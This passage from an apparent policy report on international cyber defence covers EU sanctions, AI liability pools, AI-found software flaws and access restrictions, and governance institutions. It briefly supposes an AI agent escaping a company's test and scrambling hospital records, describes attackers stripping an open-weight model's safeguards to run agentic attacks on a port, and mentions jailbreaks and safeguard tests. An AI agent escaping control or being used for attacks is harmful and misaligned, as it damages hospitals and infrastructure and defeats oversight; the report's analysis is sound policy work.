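Albania faced this uncertainty five months later, when hackers disrupted government websites and online services. On 7 September 2022 Prime Minister Edi Rama blamed Iran, cut diplomatic ties and expelled the embassy's staff. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Albania Cuts Diplomatic Ties with Iran over July Cyberattack* (2022) describes this as the first known case of a country cutting ties over a cyberattack. *Iran's Balkan front* (Zaimi, 2022) reports that Iran called the decision "unfounded". Albania hosts an exiled Iranian opposition group, which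 gave Tehran a plausible motive.

Albania considered invoking Article 5 over an alleged Iranian cyberattack but decided against it, according to Codreanu's study of NATO's cyber policy. The next day, the allies condemned the attack and promised to strengthen Albania's defences (AFP's *NATO condemns alleged Iranian cyberattack on Albania* (2022) quotes the statement). Codreanu finds this response rather vague. International Policy Digest's *Iran Seriously Misjudged Things when it Attacked Albania* praises Prime Minister Rama's restraint for keeping the dispute from becoming a coalition fight.

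The most useful support came from the United States. American experts were already in Albania, and US Cyber Command later sent a team to search Albanian networks for intruders. Washington also imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry within two days of Rama's announcement. Crisis Group quotes an American diplomat who blamed Iran for a second destructive attack that September, so exposing the July attack did not immediately stop the attackers. Breaking relations with Iran did Albania little harm because the two countries had few ties. A country that depended on its attacker for gas or loans would have found such a break much harder.

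### The EU's cyber sanctions

Since May 2019 the EU has been able to sanction people and organisations for cyberattacks from outside its borders that significantly affect the Union or its members. The Council of the EU's *Sanctions against cyber-attacks* explains that the rules also cover attempted attacks and anyone who gives attackers money, technology or other support. The EU freezes the assets of those it lists, forbids anyone to give them funds, and bans listed individuals from entering.

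The EU used this power sparingly at first. By September 2025, when officials and researchers met at RUSI, a British defence institute, it had listed only 17 individuals and four entities. By July 2026 it had listed 27 individuals and 11 entities. Much of the increase came on 13 July, when the EU and Britain announced sanctions together for the first time. They also jointly blamed Russia's security service, the FSB, for a failed attack on Poland's power grid in December 2025. ComplexDiscovery (2026) reports a British estimate that the attack could have cut off electricity to about 500,000 people in winter. In November the EU sanctioned another entity for attacks on government bodies, critical infrastructure and companies, according to the Council of the EU's *Russia’s FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026).

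All 27 EU member states have to agree to each sanctions listing, often without seeing the intelligence behind it. Seven months passed between the attack on Poland's grid and the July sanctions. Estonia waited much longer, first publicly blaming a culprit four years after an attack on its ministries (Soesanto, 2025, *Inside the Fourth EU Cyber Sanctions Package*).

There is little evidence that the EU's sanctions disrupt attackers directly. Participants at the RUSI meeting found hardly any data on frozen assets and concluded that the sanctions served mainly as a signal. Intelligence officers seldom keep money or take holidays in Europe, and some Russians have won praise at home for appearing on Western sanctions lists. American sanctions have had clearer effects on other groups. They have limited Iranian hackers' access to technology and banking and, together with seizures, made it harder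 for North Koreans to cash stolen cryptocurrency.

Criminal gangs may be the most vulnerable to a joint response, because they depend on partners who can leave. In February 2024, police from more than ten countries seized the servers of the ransomware group LockBit and published its internal data. The group came back online, but Chatham House found that its partners had lost confidence in it and that it never properly recovered. Governments have had less success with the states behind such groups. Chatham House found no public evidence that the combination of sanctions, prosecutions and disruption had changed Russia's reliance on proxies.

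### What rivals would have to accept

Rivals could not join these arrangements as they stand. Russia would not vote to freeze its own officers' assets, and the United States would not let Russia help decide which American hackers to punish. Members would first have to define the forbidden conduct without reference to who committed it and bar an accused state from voting on its own case. They would also have to accept that their own citizens could be sanctioned.

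Criminals are the most realistic first target for joint responses, as they are for binding rules. Chatham House's study of cyber proxies recommends that like-minded governments agree in advance on what would trigger a package of sanctions. Rivals could agree in advance on something smaller, such as each promising to disconnect a server on its territory within six hours if another member shows that the server is attacking a hospital, no matter who rented it. Neither government would have to say who was responsible for the attack.

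Technical help between rivals would also need to take a different form. Albania let an American military team into its networks, but China would hardly invite the same team. Rivals could instead exchange malicious code and logs, or ask a neutral country's civilian specialists to visit. They would probably have to leave countermeasures out of any agreement. A Chinese delegate told the United Nations in 2017 that states should avoid introducing "force, deterrence and countermeasures into cyberspace", and Beijing would be unlikely to authorise others to use countermeasures against it.

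### When a company's model causes the damage

Suppose a company's AI agent escapes during a test and scrambles the small state's hospital records. The company stops it the same day and admits what happened. Sanctions would do little for the hospitals, and they could persuade the next company to hide an escape. Sanctions make more sense if the company refuses to stop the agent or if the company's government protects the company.

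The small state would gain more if the company and its government had a duty to stop the agent, help restore the records and make sure that the victims receive compensation. They can begin the first two at once, without deciding who was at fault, but compensation may take months. International law already requires a state to repair the harm from its unlawful acts, but an accident at a private company may not involve an unlawful act by a state.

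*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) looks to nuclear power for ways to compensate victims without requiring proof of fault. In the 1950s, private companies hesitated to build American reactors because one accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators buy private insurance and promised government money for damage beyond what the insurance covered.

European countries built a similar system around the Paris Convention of 1960. The reactor's operator is liable even if it was not careless, and victims claim only from the operator, so they don't have to work out which supplier made the faulty part. Tran gives the current minimums as €700 million from the operator's insurance, then €500 million from its state, then €300 million from the member states together. At those minimums, €5 billion of damage would exceed the €1.5 billion total and leave €3.5 billion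 unpaid.

A similar pool for AI could pay the hospitals before anyone had finished investigating. But Tran identifies several reasons why the nuclear model fits AI badly:

- A reactor has one operator, whereas one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third run it. The last may be a start-up that could never pay for the damage.
- Governments would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident. Some harms, such as bias, build up slowly and have no obvious date or culprit.
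- High insurance minimums could exclude poor countries, and if each country set its own, victims would receive unequal protection.
- Public money could end up covering the losses of companies that keep their profits.

A pool should also let victims claim in their own country. Nuclear claims normally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened, which is usually where the reactor is. If negotiators applied this rule to AI and decided that an accident "happens" at the developer's offices, the small state's patients might have to sue in California.

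Some of these problems are manageable if the pool starts by covering damage by agents that a frontier company runs itself. The company can insure itself, and its records should show what the agent did. Fees that rise with a model's hacking ability would make the companies that create the most danger pay more. Bringing in both the United States and China, which have the most companies to insure, would be harder. China has stayed outside the main nuclear liability conventions.

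Rivals have accepted such liability before. A 1972 convention requires states to pay for damage that their space objects cause on the ground, even if they were not at fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a small reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid 3 million. The sum was small and nobody could dispute whose satellite it was, but an AI accident might lead to a large claim and be hard to trace to a particular state.

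### An AI-run attack on a port

Ransomware closed the container terminals at Nagoya, one of Japan's busiest ports, for more than two days in 2023. Suppose an unidentified group attacks the small state's main port with an open-weight model. The group removes the model's safeguards, rents servers in two foreign countries and has AI agents carry out the attack. Overnight, the agents break into the system that assigns containers to the cranes. By morning the cranes have stopped, lorries are queuing outside, and a ship carrying medicines is waiting offshore.

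**Technical help** can begin within hours if the port agrees. Foreign specialists can restore the system from backups and find out how the agents got in. Neither they nor the model's developer can switch off the rented servers, so the two host governments have to disconnect them. If that takes 12 hours and the agents can move to new servers in one hour, the hosts will always be too late unless they can also block the account that pays for the servers. Until the hosts succeed, the port may have to keep its cranes offline and move the most urgent containers by hand.

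**Public blame** isn't possible because the small state hasn't identified the attacker, and it has no evidence that the model's developer or the host countries took part. It can still publish the server addresses and the malicious code, which helps other ports.

**Sanctions** need a target as well. The EU could eventually sanction a hosting company that knowingly helped the group, but all 27 member governments would first have to agree that the company knew. Some countries can also sanction the digital wallet that receives a ransom, which might make the money harder to spend but would not restart the cranes.

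**Countermeasures** require an unlawful act by a state. If one host government ignores repeated requests to disconnect the servers, the small state could argue that the host has broken a duty not to let others misuse its territory. Governments disagree about whether that duty is legally binding. Even if it is, the small state has no team that could disable the servers. Estonia's reading of the law would allow another state to do it, while France's would not. The small state could instead plead necessity, a rule that sometimes excuses action against a grave and imminent danger when no state is to blame. A two-day port closure might not meet that test, but a closure that cut off the country's only supply of medicines might.

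**Force** is even less likely to be lawful. Delayed cargo does not look like an armed attack. If the agents dropped containers on dockworkers, more governments would accept that an armed attack had occurred, but they still would not know whom to fight. Bombing the rented servers would mean attacking the country hosting them, which might have done nothing wrong.

After a week, the port could be working again and the servers offline without anyone knowing who was responsible. The port's insurers would probably bear part of the loss. An international pool could cover some of the rest, but only if its founders had agreed to pay for attacks using models that no company was running.

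### The danger of a wrong or hasty response

The small state's allies might still suspect one of the host countries, especially if it was a rival. If they disabled its networks and were wrong about its role, they would have broken the law themselves, and the innocent country could take countermeasures against them. Disabling the rented machines might also shut down a clinic's appointment system or another company's payroll.

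Collective action also risks a disproportionate response. If the damage to the port justifies 10 units of harm and five allies each decide separately to inflict 10, each response looks proportionate, but together they inflict 50. The target country would probably see a coordinated assault and respond to that. Allies would therefore have to plan their countermeasures together and choose someone to decide when to end them.

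Waiting also has drawbacks. RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* urges governments to respond faster to attacks that fall short of force. An attacker learns very little from sanctions that arrive four years late. But a short delay is often worthwhile when a mistake would do serious harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a countermeasure brings 2 units of benefit against the right state and does 10 units of harm against the wrong one. At 80% certainty, acting at once loses 0.4 units on average. If another week of investigation raises certainty to 95% but halves the benefit, acting then gains 0.45 units on average. A government whose port was still under attack might reasonably value speed more highly.

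Even so, automatic retaliation would be dangerous, because a group could start a conflict between two countries just by routing its agents through one of them to attack the other.

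## Sharing defences and access to advanced models

Governments would face fewer hard choices about retaliation if attackers found fewer unpatched flaws. Countries can share patches in a way they can't share troops, because one patch protects everyone who installs it. But most of the flaws AI has found in open-source software are still unpatched, and a few companies decide who may use the best models to look for more.

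### Why a patch can protect everyone

A battalion can't guard two borders at once, so allies argue about where to send it and who should pay. When an operating system's makers fix a flaw, ten million machines can install the fix without reducing the protection each one gets. Allies regularly complain about free-riding, which means enjoying protection that others pay for, but it does much less harm with patches. It may even help those who paid, since every patched machine is one fewer that an intruder can use to reach others.

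The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that some shared goods depend on the best effort anyone makes, and others on the worst. One competent team anywhere can write a patch, but stopping a self-spreading program such as WannaCry requires nearly everyone to install the patch, because a few unpatched hospitals can keep the program circulating. States could therefore leave writing patches to whoever does it best, but each would have to make sure that its own hospitals install them. Sharing a patch can even put hospitals that install it late at greater risk for a while, because attackers study published fixes to learn about the flaws.

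Somebody also has to pay for the work. Much of the software is open-source, meaning anyone may read and reuse the code. It depends on maintainers, many of them volunteers, who review changes and release new versions. Few people contribute because everyone benefits from the maintainers' work whether or not they do.

### From discovery to installation

The best public record of the whole chain comes from Anthropic, which uses its models to search open-source software for flaws. The table shows the counts that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November.

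| Step | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Models flag a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms review it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirm that it is real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers receive a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers reply | 3,635 |
| Maintainers release a fix | 629 |
| Users install the fix | No count |

Six security firms try to reproduce each flaw and judge how serious it is. They had examined only one in six, and Anthropic says this human review limits the pace. It has therefore sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without outside review, often because the maintainers asked for every report. In October it also began offering projects free scans (Anthropic, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026).

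This moves the sorting to people who were already short of time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the networking tool curl, received 45 reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that, of the 34 the project had published by early November, 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, six described minor ones and nine had not yet been assessed. The model also overstates severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, among flaws rated by both the model and maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

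*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, marked 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers, which means about 4% were fixed. Anthropic's own total of 629 fixes gives about 12%. *Glasswing* (KIberblick, 2026), a German comparison of the two figures, explains that the larger one includes every fix that maintainers have released, even if they never answered the report. The larger figure is probably the better measure, because a released fix protects users even if the maintainer never replied. The choice of measure also changes the trend. VulnCheck counted only 15 new fixes between early September and November, while Anthropic's total rose from 421 to 629 over the same period. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the model, so each has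 a reason to prefer its own count.

Even the larger count is low. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, relayed figures showing that maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, by late May. The share has since doubled, but at the average pace since then, about 100 fixes a month, the 4,458 outstanding reports would take nearly four years to fix. The actual time may differ. More than half of the unfixed reports were added after early September, and some will turn out to be wrong or trivial, but outside firms have yet to review some 31,600 candidates, which could add to the backlog.

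Other people can find a flaw while it waits in this queue. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600, which suggests that many people are finding the same flaws. Attackers can find them too, although VulnCheck knew of only two cases of exploitation among 442 flaws it credits to Anthropic.

Large companies appear to patch faster. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. But outsiders can't see how many flaws such companies leave open in their own products. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that some of Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, but fewer than half of these partners would disclose how many they had patched.

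Organisations typically take three months to install patches for vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, according to a finding by the ratings firm Moody's that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October.

### The time before open models catch up

These delays matter because the best models for finding flaws do not stay exclusive for long. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, in cyber ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute had measured a gap of four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap had widened by October.

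By convention, people who find a software flaw give the maintainers 90 days to fix it before making it public. If the maintainers take the full 90 days and hospitals then take three months to install the fix, the process takes half a year, which is about the whole lead. Many of the flaws that Anthropic reports take more than 90 days to fix. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports by late May, but more than five months later they had released only 629 fixes in total.

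The lead is an average, and AISI cautions that it doesn't predict whether open models will match the sudden jump that Mythos Preview made. But defenders have little lead left in the ability to turn security fixes into working exploits. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, had done this for six Firefox releases before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. The model's weights are open, so a criminal gang can run it without anyone's permission.

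### Who could use the strongest models

The fifty or so organisations that received Mythos Preview in April 2026 belonged to Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic named only American partners at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) promised them and other participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source organisations, which do much of the fixing of software flaws. The same month, OpenAI similarly offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to leading security firms and other companies, along with $10 million in grants for using its models, according to its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). Arrangements like these, which release a model's strongest cyber abilities only to vetted defenders, are called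 trusted access.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing large suppliers is a sensible way to protect many users through a few accounts, because a large supplier's patches reach all its customers. It also means that a small state's hospital network would probably never have qualified on its own and had to wait for its suppliers.

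Access fluctuated after that. Ten days later, the American order cut off every foreign national. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), Anthropic opened Mythos 5 to more defenders through security companies in August and set up a $35 million fund, again in credits, to help maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure. But its successor, Mythos 5.1, was at first available only to some vetted American organisations, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum.

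On 6 October Anthropic merged its programmes into three tiers, which Todd describes:

- Defense Access covers analysing malicious code, responding to incidents and checking flaws. Regional hospitals, small utilities, open-source maintainers and individual researchers can apply.
- Red Team Access adds authorised break-in tests and is open only to organisations.
- Specialized Access has the fewest restrictions. It is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

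Anthropic tested the tiers with 50 attempts at a multi-stage attack. The Defense Access safeguards blocked 46 of them. The Red Team Access safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. Preventing misuse of that tier therefore depends on vetting customers well and monitoring their activity, since a stolen account would be nearly as useful to a gang as the unrestricted model.

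The small state's hospitals could now apply for an access tier. An American company would decide on the application, and another order from Washington could end the access overnight.

### The open letter of August 2026

On 27 August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an open letter on cyber defence. They warned that public services will be at severe risk unless defenders act within months (Coker, 2026, *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing*). The list of signatories later grew to more than 150, including major banks and Hugging Face, according to TechInformed.

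OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* rests on three principles: present security is not good enough, more defenders need capable AI, and the response has to be global. The signatories say all organisations should treat cyber defence as an urgent task for their leaders and fix their worst weaknesses. Security companies should help operators of critical infrastructure install and check their defences. Governments should pay for services that can't afford protection, speed up trusted access and punish attackers. AI companies should provide models, training and "significant funding".

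The letter does not oblige signatories to do any of this. It specifies no sums of money, deadlines or way to check compliance, and an organisation joins by submitting its name for approval. The eleven cyber norms are also voluntary, but governments at least have to meet every year and discuss them. Many signatories sell the products they urge others to adopt, though that doesn't make the advice bad, and most of it resembles what the Five Eyes agencies had recommended in June.

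*Collective Defense* (2026), from the security newsletter EHO Musings, objects that the signatories recommend the usual remedies with more effort and more AI. Since attackers will always find something unpatched, it argues, defenders should also limit what a compromised program can do. For example, a hospital's AI agent that reads patient records should have no way to send them outside the hospital, even if an intruder manipulates it. This is a strong point because fixes move slowly along the chain, and such limits protect against flaws that nobody has found yet.

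The letter's signatories suggest measuring progress by how many organisations have protection, how fast defenders contain attacks and whether fixes work. They could make the letter more useful without a treaty if each company published those three figures every quarter, so that outsiders could tell which companies were keeping the promise.

### For and against restricting access

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, an American research institute, opposes making restricted access the main answer. It concedes that holding back Mythos may have been right as a temporary step, because the model was the first of its kind. But it argues that open models will soon have the same abilities, so the money and attention spent on keeping people out would do more good if spent on patching and sturdier systems. The Trump administration had instead proposed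 cutting $700 million from the American cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) also argues that it is too late to confine these abilities to well-meaning users.

Stimson also objects that restriction lets a few companies and American officials decide who may defend themselves with the best tools, and that officials can use this control to discipline a company or put pressure on another country. The order of June 2026 gives this argument some support, although the danger may have been real. Amazon had warned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, in Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. Stimson expects countries that fear another such order to choose Chinese models instead.

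The best argument for restriction is that release can't be undone. As AISI points out, nobody can recall a published model or stop users from removing its safeguards. A company that has been too cautious can still open access later. Anthropic said in June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for general release. The jailbreak of Fable 5 three days after its release supports that view, as does the fact that AISI easily got past an open Chinese model's refusals by asking again.

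Both sides accept that restriction gives defenders only months, so its value depends on how they use that time. Judging by the ledger, they have mostly used it to find flaws. Wider access to search tools would lengthen the queue of unfixed flaws unless maintainers also received money, staff and already-checked reports. KIberblick, which runs a small AI search, checks every finding before reporting it and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. Its case is much smaller and easier, but the figures suggest that careful reports get better results. It would make sense to widen access first for people who fix flaws and install patches, and to keep tools that build complete attacks restricted for as long as the lead lasts.

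### Civilian technology in exchange for inspections

A state might share defences or model access because everyone gains, but it might also do so in exchange for a promise. The main precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Most members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In exchange, they get a right to peaceful nuclear technology, which the more advanced members promise to help them develop. The nuclear powers also promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but many other members complain that the nuclear powers have not done so.

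In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear powers could rise sharply within a decade. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have done so. They think help with civilian nuclear technology was an important reason countries such as Egypt and Ukraine gave up the option, though they acknowledge that American protection of allies also limited the number of nuclear powers. Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory, also received assurances about its borders that Russia later broke.

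The bargain had failures too. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Some scholars believe civilian help has spread the knowledge needed for weapons. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. On balance the treaty probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but nobody can say how much the exchange contributed.

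The same exchange is harder to arrange for software defences. A supplier could refuse to sell a reactor to a country that rejected inspections, but nobody can refuse China a patch for an open-source program, because the patch can't be released to some users and kept from others. A leader in AI can withhold early access to a model, help with installing fixes, or training for specialists, so it could offer only these in return for a promise. Even these lose value as open models improve, since a country can't be expected to accept inspections in exchange for something it will be able to download in six months.

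### How far ahead the leader can be

Stafford and Trager ask when a technological leader would keep such a bargain. In their model, two states accumulate discoveries in AI, and the leader starts with a few more than the follower. In each period a state may do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes an accident that harms both states. A discovery that only the leader has is worth *α* to it in every later period. Once both have it, each gets *α*/2. Any new discovery by the state in front may be a breakthrough that ends the contest. In every period after that, the winner gains *τ* and the loser loses *κ*.

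Under the bargain, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, the race resumes for good. As long as both comply, the leader is sure of winning, the follower gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

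In one of their examples *α* is 0.9, *τ* is 1, *κ* is 4, and each state's research causes accidents that cost both sides 0.25 per period on average. The outcome depends on the gap:

- If the follower is one discovery behind, it refuses, because it has a good chance of winning the race.
- If it is two behind, both sides accept.
- If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses.

The leader's reason for refusing is less obvious than the follower's. If the leader is so far ahead that it can hardly lose, withholding one discovery lets it keep 0.45 in every later period that it would otherwise have given away. The follower then resumes its research, and the extra accidents lower the leader's payoff by 0.25 per period, so the leader still does better by breaking the bargain. When the follower is close, breaking the bargain also puts the leader at risk of losing the breakthrough, and winning is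 worth 5 more per period than losing.

The gap has to be neither too small nor too large only under some conditions, mainly when the breakthrough matters a great deal and ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind drops out or accepts a deal. If they are worth a lot, the two sides race regardless of the gap.

The model also shows why paying a rival to hold back would fail. A follower that received a single large payment could take the money and race anyway. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop once it was too far ahead to fear the follower. The follower would foresee this and refuse the deal at the start. Sharing technology instead keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. This bargain can hold even when neither side can fully observe the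 other's actions.

For the United States and China, this suggests that a longer American lead would not necessarily make a deal easier. Anthropic favours negotiating from a lead of one to two years, but a leader that feels safe has less reason to make concessions. The model can't show whether a one-year lead is too long, because it measures the gap in discoveries, not months. In the model, the follower must also give up the most important technology entirely, which Beijing is unlikely to do. A narrower exchange looks more plausible, such as early access to defensive tools in return for a promise not to publish the weights of AI models that can build complete attacks. The two sides would still need a way to check that the promise was kept, and the leader would have to trust the follower with the tools.

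### What rivals can share safely

Sharing knowledge about AI safety can also help a rival. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) identify four dangers:

- The joint work might make AI more capable everywhere. Training models on human feedback, for instance, made them safer and also more useful.
- It might help the rival more than oneself.
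- It might reveal secrets, as joint tests of whether a model can help to build weapons would.
- It might give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in software that both sides build together.

Bucknall and colleagues find that, by these standards, verification research (ways to check what the other side is doing with AI) and shared protocols (agreed procedures for safety work) may suit cooperation between rivals particularly well. Both sides need to trust such methods before they can rely on them, so developing them together has an advantage over working separately. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together to test methods for monitoring nuclear explosions on each other's territory.

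A leader may also give safety technology away. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. The United States benefited from a lower risk of accidental explosions on either side, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

The United States and China could also share several defences against AI accidents without helping each other much to build stronger models. These include a procedure for shutting down a runaway agent, a standard form for reporting incidents and a method for keeping tamper-evident logs. Each would make accidents in the other country less likely or less harmful. Researchers could begin with these defences, since Americans and Chinese already write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two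 countries.

Tests of hacking ability are riskier to share. The United States and China would both like to know whether a new model can break into hospital computer systems, but sharing realistic test tasks would show a rival what to train its own models on. They could agree on how to run such tests and what result should delay a release, while keeping their own tasks secret.

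## Assigning the work to institutions, and in what order

Someone has to run joint tests, investigate incidents and send technicians to hospitals. No existing body could do all of this, but several could start on parts of it now. After the Second World War, governments needed eleven years to create an international nuclear agency and almost twenty-four to bring a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons into force. AI models gain dangerous abilities within months, so it matters which parts of a collective security arrangement governments build first.

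### Who could start now

| Function | Body that could start | Members | Legal power | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making rules | The UN's Global Mechanism | 193 states | Voluntary norms, by consensus | No rule on AI agents |
| Monitoring | Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | None over companies | China is absent |
| Finding facts | National cyber agencies | Most states have one | Varies, and ends at the border | No right to a foreign company's records |
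| Deciding | UN Security Council | 15 states | Binding orders to all states | Five vetoes |
| Responding | Governments where the companies and servers are | Each acts alone | National law | No firm duty to act for a foreign victim |
| Assisting | FIRST, a forum of cyber response teams | More than 800 teams | None | No guaranteed staff or money |

The network of AI institutes comes closest to a monitoring body. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* says the American institute founded the network in November 2024. A year later the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In a joint exercise on AI agents, Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information and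 Britain led those for cybersecurity, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reports.

By its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, the network had completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose tests, bring out a model's full abilities and keep logs, so that results from different countries are easier to compare. A monitoring body would need such methods, but the network can't demand a model from a company. Its members also have very unequal budgets. Britain's institute had about £66 million a year in 2025, while the American one has about $10 million.

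The UN offers scientific advice and a place to talk. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a panel of 40 experts, who may describe the risks of AI but not prescribe policy. The first Dialogue brought governments, companies, academics and civil society groups to Geneva for two days in July 2026 (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). An article on Singapore Law Watch says the UN moves slowly but has the advantage that "every country has a seat at the table".

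So far this has not brought the main powers closer. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving apart. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who has long called for human control of AI, is also leaving office. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the choice of his successor as critical.

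The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 during the financial crisis, includes the United States, China and Russia. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from 24 economies and the EU, and the Bank for International Settlements funds its small secretariat. The Board decides by consensus, and its charter creates no legal duties. Its standards still change what banks do, because the members' supervisors can order banks to follow them. In 2025 it published a common format for reporting cyber incidents at financial firms. It could extend that format to cover damage by AI agents without needing a treaty. But few countries have a supervisor with similar power over AI companies.

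National cyber agencies have most of the staff and money. CISA, the American agency, had about $3 billion in 2024, several times the regular budget of the IAEA. It can give orders to civilian federal agencies but generally not to private companies. The small state's agency probably has a handful of people, who could copy the hospital's disks but couldn't make a developer in California hand over its logs.

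### Binding the companies

States sign treaties, but companies hold the models and most of the evidence. Hugging Face learned who had broken in only because OpenAI came forward. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called voluntary self-regulation by such companies "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'*, 2026).

The most direct way to bind a company is through the law of its home state. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's law allows 72 hours. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) called the recent reports of AI agents hacking companies "a warning shot to us all". Neither law requires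 anyone to notify victims in other countries.

The US federal government has shown that it can stop a model, but only bluntly. Its order of June 2026 took Anthropic's two newest models offline worldwide for 18 days. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for intermediate options. Ten days before the order, OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal law, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision. A company that helps write the rules may weaken them, but it also knows which records exist.

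The European Union can regulate foreign companies because they want to sell there. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The accompanying code of practice allows two days for reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear how far these duties cover a model that a company is testing but has not yet put on the market, a stage when some of the most dangerous accidents could happen.

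Outside evaluators might notice problems before an incident. In September 2026 more than 100 experts set out minimum conditions for evaluators working inside AI companies, according to International Business Times' *More Than 100 AI Experts Sign a Letter* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for third parties to assess security practices as well as safety. Anthropic and OpenAI also nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). But companies can withdraw access they grant voluntarily, so governments would have to give evaluators a legal right to it.

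A short international rule could require each member state to make its companies keep their AI agents' records for a year, preserve them unaltered when a foreign government reports damage, and show them to neutral investigators who must protect trade secrets. The home state would punish companies that refused, and if it didn't, other members could close their markets to those companies' products. Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. Each country licenses its own airlines, a UN agency audits how well countries do so, and the EU bans airlines whose home countries oversee them poorly. An AI company would worry far more about losing access to the European market than about being excluded by a small state alone.

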